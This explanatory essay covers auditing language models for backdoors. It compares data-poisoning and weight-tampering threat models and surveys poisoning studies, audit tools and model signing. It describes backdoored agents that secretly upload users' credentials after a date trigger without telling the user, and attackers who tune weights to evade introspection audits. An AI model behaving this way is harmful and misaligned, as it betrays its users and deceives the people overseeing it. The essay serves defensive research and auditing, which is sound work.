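# Auditing language models against poisoned training data and tampered weights

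## What an audit of a language model is and why the attacker's access matters

An audit of a language model is an investigation of a trained model for hidden, unintended or planted behaviour. Ordinary testing scores a model's answers to a set of tasks, and a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances can still score well. An auditor suspects that this has happened, and may question the model at length, search its training data or examine the numbers inside it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses the narrower term "alignment audit" for a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective. Auditors also look for behaviour that somebody planted on purpose. A clean result is then hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model contains nothing bad or that an attacker hid the behaviour from the auditor's tools. Which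 is more plausible depends on what the attacker could change, and this was the central point of a disagreement in 2026.

### One tool, two scenarios

In April 2026 a project in the Anthropic Fellows programme produced an auditing tool, a small add-on that makes a language model answer questions about what it learned in training (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, *Introspection Adapters*). If someone has trained a model to play down fire risks, an auditor can attach the add-on and ask whether the model has any unsafe habits, and the model may answer that it plays down fire risks. In June, Merrill and zekem reported in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)* that the tool stopped revealing planted behaviour when an attacker controlled the model's weights, the numbers the model computes with.

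On its face that is a refutation. But Merrill and zekem then asked Keshav Shenoy, the tool's lead author, what he made of it, and by their account his team had been thinking of a different attacker, one who could not have carried out the attack at all. (The summary of his view is theirs; the post does not quote him.)

The critics imagined a clinic that wants a language model for patient intake and downloads one from a vendor, "EvilCorp", which has adapted Meta's Llama 405B for the job. The clinic worries that the vendor has trained the model to misbehave, for instance by steering patients toward symptoms that would make them candidates for the vendor's drugs. It therefore runs the introspection adapter on the downloaded file, but the vendor had access to every weight in that file before the clinic received it.

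According to Merrill and zekem, Shenoy had imagined a company, such as Anthropic, that sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads training examples, and the company trains its own model on them. Because the examples might install a malicious behaviour, the company then runs the adapter on the trained model. The customer may be as malicious as the drug vendor, but it never has access to the weights, so it cannot carry out the critics' attack.

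The published summary by Shenoy and colleagues fits this account. It mentions adversaries who might introduce training data with backdoors, and it includes a simulated attack through a fine-tuning service using training data that looks harmless to a monitor. So the two sides do not dispute any measurement. The critics' result should worry the clinic, but by itself it does not bear on the company's situation. The paper allows both readings, an ambiguity that Merrill and zekem think is common in auditing work.

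### What the attacker changes

A language model is in practice a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers called weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on openly released models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that set a model's behaviour, and notes that they capture what the model has learned. Llama 3.3 70B, on which Shenoy and colleagues did most of their work, has about seventy billion of them. The numbers are unlabelled, so a person who opens the file won't find a line that reads "steer patients toward our drugs". When a developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can run, copy or alter it.

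Training keeps changing a model's weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight training methods to one model, saved eight checkpoints at even intervals under each method, and tested all sixty-four as separate models. An auditor also has to treat each checkpoint as a separate model, because an audit's result applies to the checkpoint the auditor examined and may not hold if someone later alters the file.

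Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. The clinic's intake model is a fine-tuned Llama. Many models are made this way for economic reasons. *WaXup* (2026), a later paper on tools of the same family, explains that training a model from scratch is prohibitively expensive and rare, while companies and open-source communities continually fine-tune hundreds of specialised versions of the same base model.

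Many of these versions take the form of an adapter. The trainer leaves the model's seventy billion weights unchanged and trains a small separate set that the program adds to them. The most common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An adapter file is small, so people can share it by itself or merge it into the base model and distribute the result. People can use the same format to hide a behaviour or to find one. The planted behaviours that Shenoy and colleagues used to train the introspection adapter were LoRA adapters, and so is the introspection adapter itself.

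Anyone can publish such files. *SilentCall* (2026) describes the usual practice on public repositories such as Hugging Face, where people upload fine-tuned weights or adapters and others adopt them based on the benchmark scores that come with them. The victim in that paper, like the clinic before it considered an audit, neither inspects the weights nor probes the model for problems.

Someone with the model file can also edit the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, which leaves no training examples for an auditor to read. *WaXup* suggests this could become more common as language models learn to read and edit weights.

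### Backdoors, and what the auditor can see

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues built a hundred backdoored models to train their tool. One model adds spelling errors only when the user asks it to correct spelling. Other triggers are surface patterns in the text, such as "Hello!" at the start of a prompt.

This is why trying out inputs is a weak defence. An auditor who does not know the trigger has to find it by chance, and Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible strings of twenty tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) than particles in the known universe. An auditor can easily hit a trigger that covers a whole kind of task, such as spelling correction, but is unlikely to hit one that is an arbitrary string of characters.

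An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and the internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The exact access varies within these two categories. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the black-box auditor can query both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and also receives the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens at each position, which an ordinary chat window does not show. That auditor has no access to the weights, internal states, fine-tuning data or a clean fine-tuned model for comparison. The paper's white-box auditor also gets the weights and internal states of both models.

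Access to the training data can also matter a great deal. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, giving them varying access to the model and its data. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without the training data. Four teams are too few to rank the kinds of access, and Anthropic cautions that in real cases there may be no small set of documents that explains everything.

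An auditor's position depends on more than how much of the model it can examine. The clinic and the fine-tuning company each hold the complete file of their own model and can examine every weight, so both have white-box access. The company is nevertheless much better placed, because it knows where its weights came from and the clinic does not. The term "white-box audit" describes what the auditor can see and leaves open what the attacker could change.

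### Threat models and trust boundaries

The usual way to keep these questions separate is to write a threat model, a term from computer security for a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, when they can change it, and what the defender can rely on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Under supply-chain attacks on generative AI, it lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately, a distinction close to the one between the customer and the drug vendor.

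Audits of language models face two kinds of attacker. A data-poisoning attacker can supply training examples but does not run the training or touch the weights. A weight-tampering attacker can change the weights, by training or by direct editing, before the auditor or the user receives them. The weight-tampering attacker can also do everything the data-poisoning attacker can, since whoever runs the training also picks the data. An audit that holds up against weight tampering should therefore hold up against data poisoning by an attacker with the same aims. A good score on models poisoned through their data does not show that an audit would hold up against weight tampering, though readers may be tempted to infer that it does.

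Not every attacker fits one of these two descriptions. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes three attackers: an outsider who controls a small fraction of the training data and does not know whether or when the developer will collect it, an insider with privileged access to parts of the training pipeline, and a developer who is itself the adversary and controls everything up to the released weights. What the insider can do depends on which parts of the pipeline they can reach. An insider who can edit only the data is a data poisoner, while one who can edit the weights is in the vendor's position.

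A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that the attacker may have changed from the parts that the defender assumes are sound. Merrill and zekem attribute the whole disagreement to where this boundary lies. In the company's case, the training pipeline is trusted and the attacker can change only the data, whereas in the clinic's case the released checkpoint itself is suspect.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) is instead designed for a customer who pays a provider to do the fine-tuning but does not trust that provider. The malicious provider controls the whole process and might skip training steps, substitute a cheaper base model or insert a backdoor. Harmful examples in the data that the parties had already put on record are explicitly out of scope. So the company that Shenoy's scenario treats as trustworthy is the suspect in *ReplayAudit*, and *ReplayAudit* does not claim to catch the poisoned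 data that worries Shenoy's company. Neither choice is a mistake, but an organisation that used one method in the other's situation would be defending against the wrong attacker.

### An attacker who knows the audit

A threat model also has to state what the attacker knows about the defence. Merrill and zekem invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, the standard rule in security that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows exactly how it works. The principle matters for introspection adapters because Shenoy and colleagues publicly released their adapters, models, datasets and code, so an attacker can privately test a planted behaviour against the tool before using it in an attack.

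The critics also point to a precedent in image recognition. Researchers proposed defences against deliberately misleading images, and many worked against the attacks their designers had tried. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of these defences and found that seven relied on the same weakness. They designed attacks to suit each of the seven, and the attacks succeeded.

Some of the models that Shenoy and colleagues tested had extra training against confessing when questioned. Two others came from a UK AI Security Institute exercise, published in December 2025, in which a red team trained models to underperform on purpose and a blue team tried to catch them. The people who trained these models made real efforts at concealment, but they were trying to defeat direct questioning and the detection methods used in that exercise. An attacker who prepares for the adapter in particular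 would be harder to catch.

An attacker who knows how an audit works does not necessarily have more access. The fine-tuning company's customer may have read everything written about introspection adapters and still control only the training examples. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the company should assume that the customer is well informed. Whether it should also assume that the customer can rewrite its files is a separate question, which depends on how well the company guards them.

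### Two senses of "tampering"

"Tampering" can also refer to a test that evaluators carry out themselves. In what Che and colleagues call a model tampering attack, evaluators alter a model's weights or internal activity to see whether a dangerous capability that the developer tried to remove comes back. In one of their cases, a model that had "unlearned" hazardous biology answered 24% of the test questions correctly, about what guessing would give. The best attack through prompts raised this to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%, about the same as the original model's 70%.

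The evaluators in such a test partly stand in for real attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, because a malicious user can fine-tune them away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) collects such attacks and defences in one toolkit. Che and colleagues report that the success of some tampering attacks also predicts how well a model will withstand prompt attacks not yet tried on it, so tampering is informative even about models whose weights stay private.

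In all of this work, the tampering happens after the model has left its developer, or imitates what might happen then. The evaluator starts with a model whose origin is not in doubt and tests what somebody could turn it into. The clinic, however, needs to know what somebody may already have done to its model. If an attacker tampered with the weights, they did so before the file arrived, and the auditor may have no untouched copy to compare it with.

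## Deciding what the attacker can change and when

To write a threat model, an auditor can list everyone who handles the model or anything that goes into it, from the people who supply training text to the users. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into four stages: data preparation, pre-training (the long first phase, in which the model learns general language patterns from a large body of text), fine-tuning and alignment, and deployment. An openly released model is also stored on a public hub, where people other than its maker may be able to reach the file. The table lists six attackers in roughly the order in which they could act.

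| Attacker | When they act | What they can change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants web pages | Before pre-training | A small part of the training text | Data poisoning |
| Supplier of preference labels | During alignment | Judgements about which answer is better | Data poisoning |
| Fine-tuning customer | During fine-tuning | The examples in their own job | Data poisoning |
| Vendor who trains and publishes | Any time before release | Data, training procedure and weights | Weight tampering |
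| Someone who alters a file on a hub | Between release and download | The weights, and any code in the file | Weight tampering |
| Host who serves the model | After the audit | The weights and the instructions around them | Weight tampering |

### From planted pages to a hosted model

Someone who plants web pages has very little control. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add documents to the pre-training text. This attacker does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or what training comes later. They also have to act early, possibly long before anyone trains the model, so they cannot test the result or prepare for audit methods that do not exist yet.

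Preference labels enter training later, during alignment, when people compare two answers and the developer trains the model toward the one they chose. A corrupt supplier of labels may only be able to reverse some of these choices, which gives it less power than writing whole examples would. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but that researchers know less about how practical this is than about poisoning the web.

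A customer can write every example in the fine-tuning dataset. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* tested poisoned datasets on four OpenAI models through the company's public fine-tuning interface. The provider still chooses the base model, runs the training and can read the examples before training starts.

A vendor who trains and publishes a model has none of these restrictions, and doesn't need to be a large organisation. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes backdoored models that one person trained on a single graphics processor, each in between 14 minutes and a few hours. When the experimenter asked for changes to the Linux kernel, every output contained the malicious code, but the models behaved normally on every other task he tried.

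Someone who alters a model file on a hub can change the weights as freely as the vendor can, but an untouched original may still exist for comparison. *Development-time threats*, part of the AI guidance from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, notes that hubs have repeatedly hosted model files containing malicious code. That code attacks the computer that opens the file, and a scan for it will not find a behaviour hidden in the weights. People also share adapters on hubs. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which a backdoor survived when people merged a malicious adapter with harmless ones.

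The host is the last party able to change how the model behaves, and can do so after the audit. OWASP lists silent model updates among the risks of using a model hosted by someone else. After such an update, users are talking to a checkpoint that the auditor never saw. A host can also leave the weights alone and change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. No examination of the original checkpoint can detect either change. The remedy is a record of which file is running, which is part of custody.

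### Classifying by access

Sorting attacks by technique can mislead, because an attack that uses poisoned examples is not always data poisoning. In *SilentCall*, researchers built software agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They generated about 9,000 conversations and made two copies of each, one clean and one in which the system date was 2026 and the agent issued an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. They then fine-tuned the agents themselves on both copies. The resulting agents did what users asked, but once the date reached 2026 they also uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of requests. With the models' ordinary settings, the replies to the user never mentioned the upload.

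The attack uses standard data poisoning, but the attacker in the paper trains and publishes the model, and so also chooses the clean data, the training settings and the file uploaded to the hub. The researchers also tried a second phase of training with rewards they designed themselves, which someone who only supplied examples could not have done. This phase didn't make the backdoor more reliable. The attacker here is therefore a weight-tampering attacker who used poisoned data to produce the weights.

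Readers could make the same mistake about a demonstration from July 2026. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model until it wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, which relays a report in The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough, and the whole process took about an hour and cost under $100. The article calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and it gives no success rate, saying only that the model did this "reliably".

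Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself, so she controlled how long and how hard the model trained on her ten examples. Her experiment therefore provides little evidence about what ten examples would do in somebody else's training run, even if they sound easy to slip into a dataset. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian account of the story, quotes her asking whether people can trust open-weight models that others have fine-tuned and promoted online as a way to save money. The clinic has the same question about its vendor, so the demonstration is relevant to its case.

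Whether the attacker is an outsider or the model's builder also affects which experiments fairly test a defence. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work poisoned 5% of the training data or less, because an outsider has to avoid alerting the builder. A malicious builder has no such constraint and can poison all of the data, so a defence tested only at low poisoning rates has not been tested against this attacker.

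Researchers can also assume an attacker with more access than the threat they describe would require. Makhlouf and colleagues say that backdoors typically enter through poisoned data, but they assume an attacker with white-box access during training. High success rates in that setting do not show what an outsider who controls only the data could do. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker without white-box access, so their experiments are more relevant to that case.

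### Two published taxonomies

OWASP divides "broad model poisoning" into data poisoning, development-environment model poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning. In development-environment poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters or other inputs to its development, such as code, configuration or software libraries. In supply-chain poisoning, the organisation acquires a trained model that somebody has already manipulated. OWASP thus defines data poisoning by what the attacker changed, but supply-chain poisoning by where the model came from.

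The attack in *SilentCall* therefore fits two OWASP categories. Data poisoning includes the case where somebody changes the data at a supplier, the supplier trains a model on it, and the customer then obtains that model. The supply-chain entry covers supplied models manipulated through their data or parameters. The guide's practical conclusion is correct: a recipient cannot protect parameters that someone else held at the time of the attack. But an auditor who looked up the attack under "data poisoning" could easily miss that conclusion.

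The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, uses "supply chain" only for the route by which an attack arrives, and lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately under it. This division is closer to what an auditor needs, though the auditor still has to ask who ran the training.

OWASP's and NIST's categories may not match even where their wording is similar. OWASP's data-poisoning entry refers readers to NIST's entry on targeted poisoning, but the OWASP entry also covers sabotage, which degrades a model on ordinary inputs, and manipulated documents that a program puts into a model's prompt during use. Those documents never enter the weights, so an audit of the checkpoint won't find them.

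The OWASP category that covers changes to training code is a useful addition to the division into data and weights. Someone who alters the training code supplies no examples and may never open the weights file, but can still determine what ends up in it. An auditor should treat this person as a weight-tampering attacker unless there is reason to think the change was narrow.

### The difference in symbols

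Let $D$ be the defender's clean data, $P$ the attacker's examples and $T$ the defender's training procedure, including any checkpoint it starts from. $T(D \cup P)$ is then the model that comes out when the defender trains on both. If the attacker can supply at most $k$ examples, the models within reach of a data-poisoning attacker are

$$R_{\text{data}} = \{\,T(D \cup P) : |P| \le k\,\}.$$

In a fine-tuning service the customer may supply the entire job, so $D$ can be empty. The earlier training is then part of $T$.

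A weight-tampering attacker does not have to go through $T$ at all. They can deliver any weights $w$ that pass the recipient's checks $C$:

$$R_{\text{weights}} = \{\,w : C(w) = \text{pass}\,\}.$$

For the clinic, $C$ might require only that the file loads and that the model scores well on a medical benchmark. If the defender in the data-poisoning case applies the same checks and rejects any model that fails, every remaining poisoned model has weights that pass $C$. The remaining part of $R_{\text{data}}$ therefore lies inside $R_{\text{weights}}$.

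Let $H$ be the set of all weights that contain the hidden behaviour. An audit has a detection guarantee over a set of models if it flags every member of that set that is also in $H$. An audit with a guarantee over $R_{\text{weights}}$ flags every model there that is in $H$, including those in $R_{\text{data}}$, so it also has a guarantee over $R_{\text{data}}$.

The reverse does not follow, because an audit can flag every harmful model in the smaller set and miss some in the larger one. This requires that harmful models exist outside $R_{\text{data}}$, and a counting argument shows that they do. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents containing 420,000 tokens in total. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries about 17.6 bits, so there are at most about $2^{7.4\text{ million}}$ ways to write those documents. An attacker who starts with one backdoored model of 13 billion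 weights, and either flips or keeps the last binary digit of each weight, can produce $2^{13\text{ billion}}$ different files. Models usually tolerate rounding errors this small, so a great many of these files should still pass the checks and contain the backdoor. Almost none of them could have come from any choice of the 250 documents. Varying the random settings of the training run as well makes no real difference to the count.

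An audit that catches the original would probably catch its near-copies too, so these particular files are not a serious worry. The practical concern is an attacker who can find weights that keep the behaviour, pass the checks and escape the audit. Merrill and zekem showed that this is possible for introspection adapters.

Randomness in training also gives an advantage to an attacker who tampers with weights. In one configuration, *SilentCall* reports four training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Training error was almost identical across the runs, but the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. A publisher can train several times and release the model whose backdoor works best, while a customer or someone who plants web pages gets whatever result the defender's seed produces.

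### Where the argument breaks down

The derivation assumes that the auditor has the same information in both cases. We can write the audit as $A(w, I)$, where $w$ is the suspect weights and $I$ is everything else the auditor has, such as the training data or a reference model (a checkpoint assumed to be clean).

Suppose a company publishes a model, keeps the original file, and compares it byte for byte with a copy that a customer downloads from a hub. This test detects any tampering on the hub. It cannot detect poisoning from planted web pages, because the original file is then itself $T(D \cup P)$ and the downloaded copy matches it. This does not contradict the proof that a guarantee against weight tampering also covers data poisoning, because $I$ includes a clean reference file in the first case and a poisoned one in the second.

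So the guarantee carries over only if the auditor facing poisoned data has information at least as good as the guarantee requires. The fine-tuning company's information is usually at least as good as the clinic's, because it has the same suspect weights plus the examples and the checkpoint it started from. A developer that suspects its own pre-training data may not meet the condition, since every checkpoint it owns could carry the same poison.

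The more serious difficulty is that the proof concerns guarantees, while audits of language models generally come with measured success rates. Suppose researchers test an audit on 100 tampered models, only five of which they made by data poisoning alone. The audit could catch 95 and miss exactly those five, so its success rate against data poisoning would be zero. Because $R_{\text{weights}}$ contains $R_{\text{data}}$, the audit's chance of catching the hardest model in $R_{\text{weights}}$ can be no higher than its chance of catching the hardest one in $R_{\text{data}}$, but its average success rate on a sample from one set can be higher or lower than on a sample from the other.

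The fine-tuning company should look for results on models poisoned through their training data, preferably with a training procedure like its own. It should not treat a good average result against tampered weights as proof that it is safe from its customers.

### How much poison is enough

The formal comparison does not specify $k$. Earlier studies of pre-training usually expressed it as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer than small ones. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the text would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. That is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but they found that 250 were enough.

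Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the pattern was clearest with 500 documents, where the results for most of the models fell within each other's error bars.

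The study is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data, at least for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, but it is weaker evidence that 250 documents could make a model do something complicated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about data theft, and adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading models.

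Hu and colleagues tested a harder attack, a backdoor meant to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program. They pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, poisoned up to 0.1% of the text, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, and on 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

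They then reduced the amount of poisoned text for the rare-string version. At 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents, the agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. This result comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The 2,500 short documents total about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment, yet the backdoor was barely detectable here and dependable there. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but an auditor should not quote "250 documents" as though it applied to every behaviour. The agent experiment also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the text matters, because the total amount of text never changed.

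Fine-tuning experiments have varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data independently. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again found that the number mattered far more than the share. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tunings of a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The attack failed in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and also when 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

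The proportion of poisoned conversations did matter for secrecy. When at most half the conversations were poisoned, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when more than half were poisoned. A malicious publisher who is free to poison all the data therefore has a reason not to if the behaviour is supposed to stay hidden.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to install a backdoor by itself, but may install a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation, which they support with a toy model, is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own, and the clean ones help the model identify the trigger by showing it normal behaviour without the trigger. A defender who trains a test model on a suspicious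 batch alone and sees nothing wrong has therefore not shown that the batch is harmless in the full dataset.

These numbers don't establish a single threshold, because the behaviours, models and training settings were all different. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes earlier fine-tuning attacks that needed only tens of examples, and Paxton-Fear used ten, while the agents in *SilentCall* needed hundreds. For a fine-tuning service the differences may matter little, because a customer who can upload a thousand of their own examples can exceed all of these figures. A limit on quantity is a bigger obstacle to an attacker who has to get pages into a web crawl.

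The results also count against a common recommendation, found in OWASP's guidance, to outnumber the poison with harmless training data if the poisoned examples are few. In the experiments that varied the amount of clean data, adding more did not stop a fixed number of poisoned examples from working, and in the mixtures that Clarke and colleagues tested, it helped them work. However, when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

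## Deciding what the auditor can trust

The comparison of the two attackers assumed that the auditor has equally good information in both cases, but often the attacker supplied some of that information. For example, a vendor that delivers a backdoored model can also deliver a false account of its training data. Before choosing a test, an auditor should go through everything they have and ask who could have changed it.

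### The auditor's materials

At a minimum, the auditor can chat with the model. They may also see its next-token probabilities or have its weights. They may have its training data, a reference model, some examples they know to be clean, or a suspicion about what the attacker planted, as the clinic has about its vendor's drugs.

The table shows which of these items an auditor can still trust. Its last column covers a provider that keeps the model on its own servers and may lie when the auditor queries it.

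| Item | Attacker supplied only data | Attacker changed the weights | Provider hosts the model and may lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Genuine | Genuine if the auditor runs the file | Not trustworthy |
| Output probabilities | Genuine | Genuine if the auditor runs the file | Not trustworthy |
| Weights | Genuine product of the defender's training | Not trustworthy | Usually withheld, and may not be the deployed file |
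| Training data | Genuine, poison included | Not trustworthy if the attacker supplied it | Not trustworthy |
| Reference model | Sound if it predates the poison | Sound if it comes from an independent source | Sound if it comes from an independent source |
| Clean examples | Sound if the auditor checked them | Sound if the auditor checked them | Sound, but the provider may recognise them |
| Suspected behaviour | May be wrong | May be wrong | May be wrong |

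Genuine evidence can contain harmful or false material. The fine-tuning company's training data is useful to its auditor because it still contains the customer's poisoned examples. Chat answers are genuine if they come from the suspect model, even if someone trained that model to give false answers about its own behavior.

The clinic can get a reference model by downloading Llama 405B from Meta. If it accepted an "original" copy from EvilCorp instead, a scanner that compares the two models would only be comparing two of EvilCorp's files. The clinic's suspicion is the only item an attacker can't alter, but it narrows the search, so a test for drug promotion could pass a model that leaks patient records.

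### Similar tasks, different auditors

Papers on finding planted behaviour make very different assumptions about the auditor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) assumes an auditor who can only type prompts and read replies. The auditor starts with an ordinary prompt such as "How are you?" and returns each reply as the next prompt, up to ten times, in the hope that the text will drift toward the fine-tuning data and hit a trigger. In tests on six backdoored models, with twenty starting prompts each, the method exposed five of the models. Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a detection, but 92% of the alarms were correct.

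The method needs no weights, training data, reference model or knowledge of the trigger. It does need a way to recognise malicious output, which was easy here because the planted backdoors printed explicit malicious strings. The clinic would find it much harder to recognise a slight preference for one company's drugs. The assumption about weights is also a little odd, since the defender in the paper has downloaded the model and so has the weights.

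The auditor in *Localize-and-Detect* doesn't know what the attacker planted or where. The task itself triggers the attack. For example, a model might insert a particular place name whenever someone asks for a short verse. The method first compares the fine-tuned model's output probabilities with the base model's on 141 candidate tasks and keeps the three tasks where they differ most. It then looks for wording that recurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of these tasks and never appears in the base model's answers.

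This auditor does not need a description of the malicious output, but it does need a clean base model and a task list that includes the right task. The paper assumes that the attacker can only add training examples, which leaves the base model clean. That assumption could fail if one vendor supplied both the base model and the audited model, and the method would then discard any planted wording that both models share.

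*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) gives the auditor the weights and a small set of clean examples, but no training data. The method works on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each class, the auditor trains a small adapter toward it and measures how far and in what direction the weights move. If a backdoor already leads to that class, the movement should be small and well aligned with the existing weights. The auditor runs this test twice, once with the clean examples and once with images generated from the model itself. On 89 backdoored classifiers, the two tests agreed 69.7% of the time, and the class they agreed on was the attacker's target in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, the auditor kept about two candidate classes, which included the target only 63.0% of the time.

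This result may not carry over to language models, which have no short list of possible outputs to work through. Ranking the three auditors by how much of the model they can see would also be a mistake. *Localize-and-Detect* gave its auditor the weights and internal states as well, but the auditor located the affected task no better than before. Access to the base model and the list of tasks mattered more.

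### From Monday to Friday

An auditor's materials can also go out of date from one day to the next. Suppose an auditor calibrates a tool on Monday by fitting it on models whose behaviour they already know. A company trains the suspect model on Tuesday, the auditor examines it on Wednesday, and the company deploys it on Friday.

When applying Monday's tool to a model trained on Tuesday, the auditor assumes that the new model will resemble the known ones, including in how an attacker might install a behaviour. The auditor also assumes that the attacker has not prepared for the tool, which is doubtful if the tool was already public on Monday.

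The data-poisoning threat model assumes that nobody changes the trained model file between Tuesday and Wednesday, when the auditor opens it. If someone could write to the company's storage on Tuesday night, the auditor faces a weight-tampering attacker, even if the customer supplied only training examples. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes how an insider could exploit the same gap by altering a model after training ends and before the company publishes it.

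Between Wednesday and Friday, the auditor assumes that the company deploys what they examined. An innocent change can break this assumption too. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to cut running costs, and the quantised file is a different checkpoint from the audited one. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such transformation requires a new measurement and signature. The assumption must also hold after Friday, for as long as people use the model.

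Custody records show who could have changed the file, so they can support the assumptions about Tuesday night and Thursday, but they can't show whether Monday's models resembled Tuesday's. Protecting weights from theft doesn't show that they are unaltered either. RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights, covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and leaves protecting a model's integrity out of scope.

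### What hashes and signatures prove

The simplest custody tool is a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the hash of a given one.

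The auditor can therefore record the checkpoint's hash on Wednesday, and the company can compute it again on Friday. If the hashes match, the files are identical. But the auditor has to keep Wednesday's hash somewhere safe. If it is on the same server as the model, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The publisher has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can look up. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Signing and checking go as follows:

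1. The publisher computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The recipient checks who signed and decides whether to accept that signer.
5. The recipient checks the signature on the manifest.
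6. The recipient computes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest.

Private keys can leak, so the format also supports Sigstore, a set of free signing tools. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, a training job can obtain a certificate tied to its identity that lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. An insider who signed a rogue model in the company's name would leave a record there that others could find.

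If all the checks succeed, the recipient knows that nobody has changed the files since the named party signed them. Of the six attackers in the earlier table, the checks stop the one who alters a file on a hub. They also stop a host from swapping the weights, as long as someone other than the host can run them. They don't stop EvilCorp, which can sign its backdoored model like any other publisher, so the clinic's check would succeed. They also don't help against planted web pages, because the file is already poisoned when the developer signs it.

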